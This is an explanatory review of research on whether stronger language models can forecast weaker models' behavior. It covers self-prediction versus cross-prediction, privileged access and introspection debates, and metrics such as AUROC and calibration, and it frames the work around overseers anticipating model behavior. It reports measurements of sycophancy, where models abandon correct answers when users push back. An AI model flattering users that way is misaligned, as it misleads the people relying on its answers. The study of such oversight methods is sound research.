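# Do stronger language models predict weaker models' behavior? The empirical evidence

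## What it means for one model to predict another

Developers learn how a language model behaves mainly by running it on many prompts and recording its responses. Behavior prediction aims to provide some of that knowledge without the runs. A predictor forecasts what a target model will do, and the experimenter then runs the target to score the forecast. The predictor may be another language model, a simple statistical rule, or the target itself. Researchers call it self-prediction when a model forecasts its own behavior and cross-prediction when it forecasts a different model's. If more capable models made better forecasts, developers could use their strongest model to anticipate how the others would behave, and much of the research bears on whether they can.

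### What a predictor forecasts

The hardest thing to predict is the target model's exact output. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes this among nine tasks in which models answer questions about their own behavior, and scores the prediction by its similarity to the model's actual output.

Most experimenters ask for less than the full answer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked for a property of the answer, such as its second character, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They did this because a model asked "what would your output be, given this prompt?" can ignore the framing and just answer the prompt. Asking for a property forces one further step.

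A predictor can also forecast whether the target's answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025), predictors gave the probability that the answer was correct, sometimes after seeing the answer and sometimes after seeing only the question.

A forecast can also be a rate that covers a whole class of situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam often used to test language models. The predictor had to estimate the rate for each subject.

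Finally, a predictor may have to judge whether a change to the prompt, called a counterfactual, would change the behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two parameters. A good predictor would have predicted this drop. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version, in which the predictor sees how a model diagnosed one patient and forecasts its diagnosis of a slightly different patient.

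### Why an overseer would want forecasts

Tests cover only a small part of what a deployed model will encounter. Blandfort and Pawar point to long tasks and those involving software tools or several parties, which are expensive to stage and hard to measure faithfully. A reliable forecast would cover some of these cases. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, consider a more routine use, helping a system that handles many queries decide whether to answer each one, flag it or pass it to a human. Rerunning the model ten times per query would show how stable its answer is, but would take ten times the computation. Thee Ho, in the post *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*, adds that success at prediction might measure how well researchers understand a model, and that advance warning matters most for dangerous behavior outside the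 range of past tests.

Binder and colleagues concede that, for their tasks, one could simply run the model and see what it does, and Karvonen and colleagues concede the same for theirs. Scoring a forecast requires running the target model at some point, so the experiments use tasks where forecasts are least needed. They can establish whether one model can predict another on tasks that are easy to run, but not whether that skill carries over to a week of autonomous work or to a situation too dangerous to stage.

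### Three sources of skill

A model can predict another model well because it can solve the task itself, because it knows how AI assistants generally behave, or because it knows something about the particular model it is predicting. Greater capability does not help equally with all three.

Greater capability helps a predictor solve the task its target is given. A predictor that can do the arithmetic can work out what a competent target will answer and recognize a wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues use this ability to explain why one model in their study judged answers better than another only when the answers were visible.

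Knowledge of AI assistants in general is useful because models resemble one another. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared three models of similar size. On average, any two of them were either both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A predictor can therefore look well informed by assuming that the target succeeds and fails on the same questions as the predictor itself. The cross-model mean, a forecast that averages the measured behavior of other models, uses the same resemblance without asking any model to predict anything. Greater capability may well improve this general knowledge too. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that whatever frontier models gain in prediction comes from a better theory of AI assistants in general, though the overall gain in their data was too small to be sure of.

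*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) forecasts the capabilities of models from early 2026, using earlier models as reference points and judges. On science tasks, the error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. When the same study held the reference models fixed and forecast both older and newer models, the forecasts worsened as the targets got further from the references in either direction, so the new models' greater capability does not seem to fully explain the errors. This suggests that a predictor much stronger than its target may do as badly as one much weaker, at least when it reasons from models like itself.

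A prediction can also draw on knowledge of how the particular target differs from its peers. Ashuach and colleagues isolate this knowledge by scoring predictions only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where resemblance doesn't help. How much a model differs from its peers depends heavily on the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliably measurable variation specific to one model is about 0.04 for accuracy across exam subjects, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for one of their tests of whether agents stick to a policy.

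Greater capability might not help a model predict another model's behavior, because prediction requires information about the target. A professor who can mark an exam perfectly still doesn't know which questions a student she has never met will miss. She needs the student's old exams. The equivalent for a model is a behavioral record, meaning stored examples or measured rates of what the target did before. The other possible source is privileged access, meaning information about a model's own states that the model can use but an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. An outside model has no privileged access to the target, however strong it is.

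A model's past behavior is a guide to what it will do in similar circumstances. Ho put yes-or-no questions about personality and opinions to nine models and tried to predict each model's responses in two ways: from other models' responses to the same question, and from the target model's own stored responses to similar questions. The target's own responses were the better predictor for eight of the nine models, even after Ho excluded the closest matches. They failed as a predictor when Ho put the words "Hitler mode" in front of each question and looked up stored responses to the ordinary versions.

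Capability could still help indirectly. A stronger predictor may learn more from the same record of a model's past behavior, much as an experienced teacher learns more than a novice from a stack of old exams. Only experiments can show how large this effect is.

Studies of self-prediction offer some indirect evidence that more capable models aren't always better at predicting model behavior. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that smaller models answered fewer questions correctly, but their confidence in their answers remained largely as reliable. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, some small and mid-tier models were better than stronger ones at telling whether an edit would change their answer. Both results concern models judging themselves, so they are at best suggestive about how well a strong model can judge a weak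 one.

### Scoring a forecast

A hypothetical target model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. For each question, another model, the predictor, forecasts whether the target will get it right. The predictor's accuracy is the share of these forecasts that are correct.

If a target model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a predictor that says "right" every time is 80% accurate without using any information about individual questions. The score from always guessing the target's most frequent response is the most-common-answer baseline. Binder and colleagues count any self-prediction that does not beat it as a failure. Zeng and colleagues point out that such a baseline can be very high. If prompt edits change a target's answer in only 5% of cases, a predictor that always says "no change" scores 0.95. They therefore report skill, the amount by which a score exceeds that of this kind of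 fixed guess.

A stronger model might be able to solve all 100 questions. If it predicts that the target will succeed wherever it would itself, it says "right" every time and scores 80, so its ability hasn't helped. If it is told that the target will miss 20 questions, but not which ones, and picks 20 at random, its score falls to 68 on average, because only 64 of its 80 "right" calls and 4 of its 20 "wrong" calls are correct. If it is shown the target's answers, it can compare each with its own and score close to 100, but it is then only grading the answers and has learned nothing about the target's habits.

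| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "right" | 80% | 0.5 |
| Picks 20 questions at random as misses | 68% on average | 0.5 on average |
| Picks 20 questions as misses, 10 of them truly missed | 80% | 0.69 |
| Solves all 100 questions and sees the target's answers | near 100% | near 1 |

The third row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. That predictor is only as accurate as the one that always predicts "right", yet it identifies half of the target's misses. AUROC captures this difference by measuring the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If missed questions are the positive cases, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a missed and an unmissed question. The predictor ranks 700 correctly and ties on 800, so its AUROC is (700 + 400) / 1,600, or about 0.69.

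Forecasts often come as probabilities, and then it matters whether the numbers mean what they should. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the usual version, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out, one sorts the *n* forecasts into bins by stated probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

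where $|B_m|$ is the number of forecasts in bin *m*, conf is their average stated probability, and acc is how often the event came about. A predictor that gives the invented target an 80% chance on every question has a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC is still 0.5. Good calibration is compatible with having no idea which answers will be wrong.

For rates, researchers mostly use correlation. Pearson's coefficient, *r*, compares the forecast rates $\hat{y}_i$ with the measured rates $y_i$ across situations:

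$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. A value of 1 means that forecasts and measurements lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The coefficient ignores the overall level, so forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have an *r* of 1 when the true values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, even though each forecast is 0.4 too low. Blandfort and Pawar use *r* as their main score and also report the average error and its direction. They score a constant forecast as zero.

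A low correlation can result from noisy measurements. If a target shows some behavior half the time and an experimenter samples ten responses, the measured rate will be 0.4 or lower more than a third of the time, so even a predictor that knew the true rates would not match the measured ones exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a predictor could reach, given the randomness in the target's measured behavior. Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by simulation and drop cases in which the behavior is too noisy or too constant to rank meaningfully. If the ceiling is 0.6, an *r* of 0.3 is half the best attainable score.

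### What "stronger" means

Researchers use "stronger" in several ways. Xiao and colleagues call Qwen2.5-72B stronger than Llama3-70B because it scores 83.5% on MMLU against 78.3%, though the two are nearly the same size. Binder and colleagues rank GPT-4o above Llama 3 based on results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's reply is better. Others mean that a model has more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or belongs to a later generation.

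Different ways of ranking models by strength mostly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale by fitting a capability number for every model and a difficulty number for every test. The resulting ranking broadly matches users' experience. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capability on its own scale has a correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. The median correlation between the rankings from two benchmarks is about 0.81, and the correlation with human preference is somewhat lower, at 0.70 across 69 models.

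Parameter count and benchmark scores can rank models differently. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Its predecessor has 397 billion, but the new model scored higher on two coding tests, 77.2 to 76.2 and 59.3 to 52.5, according to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*. The parameter count is itself ambiguous, because the older model uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, according to release notes quoted in Willison's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026). By that measure, the newer model is larger. A single score can also mislead, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) repeats a warning from the research group Epoch AI that narrow models can rank low on its index while being very capable in their own field.

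No standard benchmark measures how much a model knows about other models. A model that is stronger at coding may be no better at predicting when another model will flatter users.

### The comparisons in the experiments

The direct test of predictor strength gives a weak model and a strong model the same evidence about the same target and compares how well they predict its behavior. This test is less common than one might expect, and many experiments that seem relevant vary something other than predictor strength.

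Some studies compare how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned two models, that is, trained them further, on examples of one model's behavior, then tested which predicted that model better. A model could do better on this test through general ability rather than self-knowledge, so they repeated it with the roles reversed. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, general ability alone can't explain the result. Mayne and colleagues make a related comparison between a model's explanations of its own answers and an outside model's explanations of the same answers. The outside model is sometimes stronger. Both studies test whether models have privileged access to their own behavior, and they provide only incidental evidence on how a predictor's strength affects its accuracy.

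Other studies compare trained predictors with prompted ones. Levy and colleagues trained small forecasters on a target model's record and compared them with two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which received only instructions and the same reasoning by the target. If a small forecaster predicts better, then training on the record can outweigh general capability, but the comparison doesn't show how well a frontier model would do with the same training.

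In weak-to-strong experiments, a less capable model supervises or predicts a more capable one. *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took fifteen openly available models and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representation of a question to estimate whether a stronger model would answer it correctly. An overseer of the most capable model in existence would have only weaker models, or the model itself, to make such predictions.

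## GPT-4o trained to predict Llama 3, and the dispute over self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2024, to predict how Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model from Meta, would respond to short prompts. They gave GPT-4o thousands of examples of Llama's behavior, and trained Llama on the same kind of examples to predict itself. On sets of prompts that neither model had been trained on, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time.

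Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama has privileged access to its own behavior. Their design, in which both models train on the same record and then swap roles, works as a general test for such access. They say a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and question, does not. Knowing that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't count as introspection, because most models can work that out.

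### One question from prompt to score

In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the target model answers "Togo". The researchers then build a training example from a property of that answer, here its second character. The training example presents the prompt as a hypothetical, asks what the second character of the response would be, and gives "o" as the correct reply. Each predictor trained on about 30,000 such examples.

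The training examples came from six datasets. Three had the model complete sentences from Wikipedia or continue lists of countries or colors. Two contained dilemmas about wealth and power, and the last was ARC, a set of school science questions. Another six datasets were used only for testing: story sentences, lists of animals, lists of English words, dilemmas about short-term reward and about survival, and MMLU. The properties to be predicted were the same in training and testing. For example, a model trained to give the second character of a country was tested on the second character of an animal. The test therefore measures transfer to new prompts but not to new kinds of question.

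To score a prediction, the researchers asked the predictor the hypothetical question, gave the target the prompt alone in a separate conversation, and compared the predicted property with the real one. They set the target's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0 so that it gave its most likely answer. The predictor had to reply at once, with no written reasoning, because a model predicting itself could otherwise have written out the animal and copied the letter.

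GPT-4o learned from Llama's answers in the same format, so the questions were still about what "you" would do. To check whether this wording hurt GPT-4o's accuracy, the researchers had it predict GPT-4 with "another model" in place of "you". Accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 scored 48.6% when predicting itself.

### How well each model did

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at self-prediction from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Some of the gain probably came from the models becoming more willing to answer, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or replied in the wrong form, and such replies counted as errors. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.8% on the second character of its response, but only from 7.4% to 8.8% on the third word, where it did not beat the baseline of always guessing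 the most common answer.

The advantage ran both ways: GPT-4o predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%).

The size of the 17-point gap is less certain than its direction. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of training data, GPT-4o predicted Llama with 35.1% accuracy after the same 30,000 examples, and Binder and colleagues don't explain why this differs from 31.8%. The higher figure reduces the gap to 13 points. More data would not have closed it, since accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000 and then stopped rising.

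GPT-3.5 was the exception, predicting itself only 0.8 points better than other models did on the test datasets. On new prompts from the training datasets, stronger models predicted it better than it predicted itself. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out things like the second character of its own answer.

An appendix to the published paper holds something closer to the question of predictor strength. A chart there gives the match between each model's predictions and each model's behavior, which makes it possible to compare several outside predictors of the same target. These are the accuracies in percent, with a dash where no predictor trained on that target:

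| Target | Itself | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | – | 42 | 37 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 38 | – | – | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 49 | 32 | – | – | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | 37 | – | 34 | – |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, was the worst outside predictor whenever another outside model predicted the same target, and GPT-4o beat Llama at predicting GPT-3.5. Greater strength therefore seems to help an outside predictor a little, by between 2 and 10 points, but never enough to beat the target at predicting itself. I would treat these numbers with some caution. The GPT-4 figures are about 3 points higher than those elsewhere in the paper, the chart's labels don't make clear whether every predictor learned from the same version of the target, and GPT-4 may predict GPT-4o well because the same company built both.

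The same chart also compares each predictor's forecasts with the predictor's own behavior. After GPT-4o was trained on Llama's record, its forecasts matched Llama's behavior 32% of the time and GPT-4o's own behavior 42% of the time. All nine models trained on another model's record gave forecasts that matched their own behavior more often than the other model's.

### Changed behavior and long answers

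If a model had only memorized facts about its behavior, its predictions should go out of date when the behavior changes. Binder and colleagues tested this on the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself. They trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. This also changed its answers to other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

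The effect was strong for GPT-4o and GPT-4 but less consistent for Llama. On average, Llama's predictions matched its new behavior 30.4% of the time and its old behavior 19.5% of the time. But when Llama was asked whether its answer would fall within a given set of options, its predictions matched its old behavior 69.6% of the time. The method is also fragile, since models trained on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers began to lose the ability to predict their own behavior.

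The accuracy of self-prediction also fell quickly as the answers got longer. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting how long their response would be, what they would name a story's main character, or whether their film review would be positive.

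### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they call self-simulation, that would explain both the successes and the failures. A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If the hypothetical prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", the early layers might arrive at "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers might then pick out the second letter, "u". Self-simulation fits the failure on long outputs, because a model can't compose a whole film review in a single pass.

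Self-simulation also fits a result on probabilities. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated predictor should give the second character as "a" with 70% probability. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, yet after self-prediction training Llama's probabilities for the second character were off by 8.7 points on average, down from 23.0. Cross-prediction training reduced the error only to 21.3. On dilemmas, however, Llama's error was larger after self-prediction training (25.3) than after cross-prediction training (19.5). The researchers did not look inside the models to check for self-simulation.

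Researchers disagree about whether self-simulation counts as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model must form a representation about those states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. In their view, the result for Llama and GPT-4o is compatible with a model running its ordinary computation, which would meet the first condition but not the second.

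This distinction matters less for forecasting than for philosophy. A model's prediction of its own behavior can be correct even if the model made it by simulating itself. But self-simulation works best on short answers, where running the model takes the least compute.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Reading a thermometer to check for a fever is not introspection, since anyone else could read it too. Under a strict reading of this definition, even Llama's success may not count as introspection. An outsider with access to Llama could give it the bare prompt and read off the second character, with about the same computation and hardly any errors.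 Song and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access.

### What the gap implies for a stronger overseer

An overseer would usually be a strong model with no special training on the target. The 17-point gap does not measure how well such a model would predict the target, because the GPT-4o in that comparison had trained on Llama's record. In the appendix chart, GPT-4o's answers about itself matched the trained Llama's behavior 29% of the time before any training and 32% after 30,000 examples. Training on the record therefore helped GPT-4o very little on these tasks, and the 29% starting figure suggests that general capability had not helped it much either.

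But greater capability helps little on these tasks. No animal is the correct one to follow sheep, lion and cow, and Llama's choice depends on accidents of its training. An overseer would more often need to predict behavior that follows some pattern, and it could study examples and reason in writing before answering.

The 2024 preprint contains one test closer to that use. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time and Llama 74.5%, against a baseline of 50%. This suggests that giving in to a doubtful user follows patterns any capable model can learn from examples of Llama's behavior, whereas the second letter of an animal Llama names does not. But the test covers only one behavior and one pair of models, and it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would predict Llama without training.

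### Models that had no training in self-prediction

The self-advantage in these experiments appeared after fine-tuning. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) looked for it in 21 openly available models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, that had not been fine-tuned this way. They also raised the main objection to the earlier work, which is that a model may predict itself best only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

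Their method needs two measurements. A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, so for two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, $S_1$ and $S_2$, its underlying preference is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measurement, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If models have privileged access, a model's replies should follow its own underlying preferences more closely than those of a near-identical model. In outline, the researchers tested for a bonus for the same model after allowing for similarity:

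$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B]$$

The bracket equals 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise, so privileged access would make $\beta_2$ positive. Some of the models were very closely related, such as copies of one design that started training from different random numbers.

The researchers kept the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's replies and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies matched the preferences of closely related models about as well as its own, and after the researchers controlled for similarity between models, the replies matched its own preferences slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two continuations of a text, gave the same result on Wikipedia,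 recent news, grammatical nonsense and random words. An analysis of only the largest models also gave the same result.

This is good evidence that untrained models don't use their own probabilities when they answer questions about language. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-knowledge before training. Song and colleagues are right that the earlier experiment never compared a model with a near-identical one. Their data also slightly favor strong predictors, since larger models' replies better predicted the underlying preferences, especially those of other large models.

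The study of sampling temperature by Song, Lederman and colleagues is less informative. Earlier researchers had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They varied whether the sentence should be factual, crazy or neither, and whether it should be about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Models asked for a crazy sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those asked for a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting.

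The researchers then had each model judge the temperature at which sentences were generated, using its own sentences and those of the other models. Models judged their own temperature no better than they judged the others'. But accuracy was no better than chance in either case, so the lack of a self-advantage is weak evidence about self-knowledge. It is also odd to expect a model to know its temperature, because the software applies it to the output probabilities after the network has computed them. The model can pick up traces of it only from the resulting words.

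### Success without looking inward

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments on internal states rather than future answers, but their control is useful for both kinds of experiment. In one experiment, other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity and asked the model to predict a new sentence's group from examples. The model succeeded, which suggested that it had access to its own activity. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' initial word representations, before the model had processed them. The classifier did as well as the model or better. When they defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the model's activity, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the larger group.

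They found the same weakness in an experiment on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might know that Paris is the capital of France while its prompt claims that the capital is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels its internal support for one of the answers fell into. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, predicted its support for the true answer with 48% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

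Another experiment tested whether models can detect when a researcher adds a concept directly to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt only told the model to be obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B often reported this as tampering with their internal activity. They still could not reliably tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

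To show privileged access, a model therefore has to predict itself better than another model does from the same input. Binder and colleagues made this comparison with the cross-trained model, so their evidence is stronger than that from the experiments above. Mayne and colleagues also compared models given the same input, and found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over those of outside models. The evidence from experiments on prompt edits is mixed.

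### Explaining a model's computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the test to a model's inner workings. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this hypothesis among four core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

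The main task was to describe features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to particular inputs. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description of a new feature by its similarity to a reference description. They also had the models describe whole internal states and scored those descriptions by how well they predicted the real activity. Both scores are out of 100.

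| Model giving the descriptions | New features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

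The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the target, which has 8 billion parameters. On whole internal states, it also did worse than copying. Part of the shortfall comes from a translation step that the researchers had to add because the larger model's internal states have a different size. When they first trained that step to align the two models' activity, the larger model improved by 10 points on new features and nearly tripled its score on whole states.

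Models closely related to the target largely share whatever access it has to its own internal activity. Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the target, described the target's features as well as the target did. So did the version of the target trained to follow instructions, though it was slightly worse at describing whole states. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity in internal activity predicts how well one model explains another.

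Another task from Li and colleagues is closer to behavior prediction. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" and trained models to predict whether, and how, its answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen predicted the full outcome correctly 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9%, mostly because it rarely predicted any change. General ability may account for some of the gap between the two trained models, since Llama-3.1-8B is older, and the comparison included no close relative of Qwen.

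### Reports that follow new behavior

Fine-tuning a model to describe its own behavior also changes that behavior, so by the end of training the examples describe an earlier version of the model. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used this shift to test whether the model's reports match the earlier version or the current one. Because the two versions are about as similar as models get, this is a hard test of whether resemblance alone explains how well a model's reports match its behavior.

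They started with Qwen3-8B and recorded how its answers changed when they removed a cue from the prompt. The cue was a hint in an exam question, a framing that made a moral story first-person or third-person, or a description of the user's role in a request the model might refuse. They then trained the model to report those changes, with a penalty whenever its ordinary answers drifted from the original ones:

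$$\text{loss} = \text{error in reports} + \lambda \times \text{drift in behavior}$$

The model's behavior still drifted somewhat. Where its old and new behavior differed, its reports matched the new behavior 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral stories and 63% for refusals, even though no training example had described the new behavior. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model's behavior drifted much further and its reports matched the old behavior better.

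The effect persisted when the training examples came from another model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's examples with ones describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The trained Qwen still described its own behavior better than Llama's, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, they taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them. It then predicted the effect of removing the hint on those questions with 90.5% accuracy, while a version that had not learned the answers performed at chance.

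Similarity therefore explains much of what looks like self-knowledge, but probably not all of it. It explains the grammar results and why Llama-3-8B could describe Llama-3.1-8B so well. It doesn't easily explain why a model's reports would follow its new behavior instead of the nearly identical behavior it was trained to report. Self-simulation does explain this, because the model would be running its current computation. Guo and colleagues found some support for self-simulation inside the network. For exam hints, changes to internal activity that altered the model's answer also altered its report, with a correlation of 0.89 across the places they changed. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

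Nobody has yet added a model nearly identical to Llama to the original comparison between GPT-4o and Llama. If Llama predicts its own behavior by simulating itself, such a model should come close to Llama's own score of 48.5%, because its computation is nearly the same, while a much stronger model from another family should not.

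## Predicting whether another model's answer is right

Predicting whether an answer is correct would usually be more useful to an overseer than predicting the second character of an animal's name. A strong predictor also has a better chance at this task, because it may be able to work out the right answer itself. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and the somewhat weaker Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU.

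### With and without the answer

The target models answered the MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with the answer key marked each response right or wrong. The researchers trained each predictor on about 10,000 marked responses from one target and tested it on about 3,500 other questions. The predictor had to reply "yes" or "no" to whether a response was correct, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as its forecast. In a second version, the predictor saw only the question and the target's name, and had to forecast whether the target would answer correctly.

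| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, answer visible | AUROC, answer visible | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |

When the answer was visible, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether each model's answers were right. It was 3.7 points more accurate than Llama on Llama's own answers. On Qwen's answers, it was only 0.2 points more accurate, but its AUROC was clearly higher. When the answer was hidden, the two did about equally well. The gap between 78.2% and 77.6% is about 20 questions.

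Nearly all of Qwen's lead in predicting Llama disappeared when Llama's answer was hidden. Information about Llama, such as which subjects it is weak in, would have helped even without the answer. The likelier explanation, which Xiao and colleagues also give, is that Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly and was grading Llama's answers. This would also explain why Qwen judged Llama's answers better than its own. Qwen can solve many of the questions that Llama misses, but when Qwen is wrong, it tends to judge its wrong answer correct.

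The same study has a more direct test of predictor strength. Xiao and colleagues trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to judge the answers of all three. These are the accuracies with answers visible:

| Target | 4B predictor | 12B predictor | 27B predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

The larger predictor scored higher in every row. Going from the smallest predictor to the largest raised the score by 14 points when the target was the smallest model and by 3 points when the target was the largest. That fits the same explanation, since a large model can solve many questions that a small one misses but few that it misses itself.

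The pattern appears even without training. In a grid of five untrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B had the highest AUROC for every target, between 0.79 and 0.84. It scored lowest when predicting itself.

### How much the hidden-answer result can show

Always answering "right" would score 78.3% for Llama and 83.5% for Qwen, and with the answer hidden, none of the four trained predictors beat that baseline. The two predictors of Llama's correctness scored 77.6% and 78.2%, about what one would expect if neither could tell which questions Llama would miss. Their similar scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether Llama predicts its own correctness better than Qwen does.

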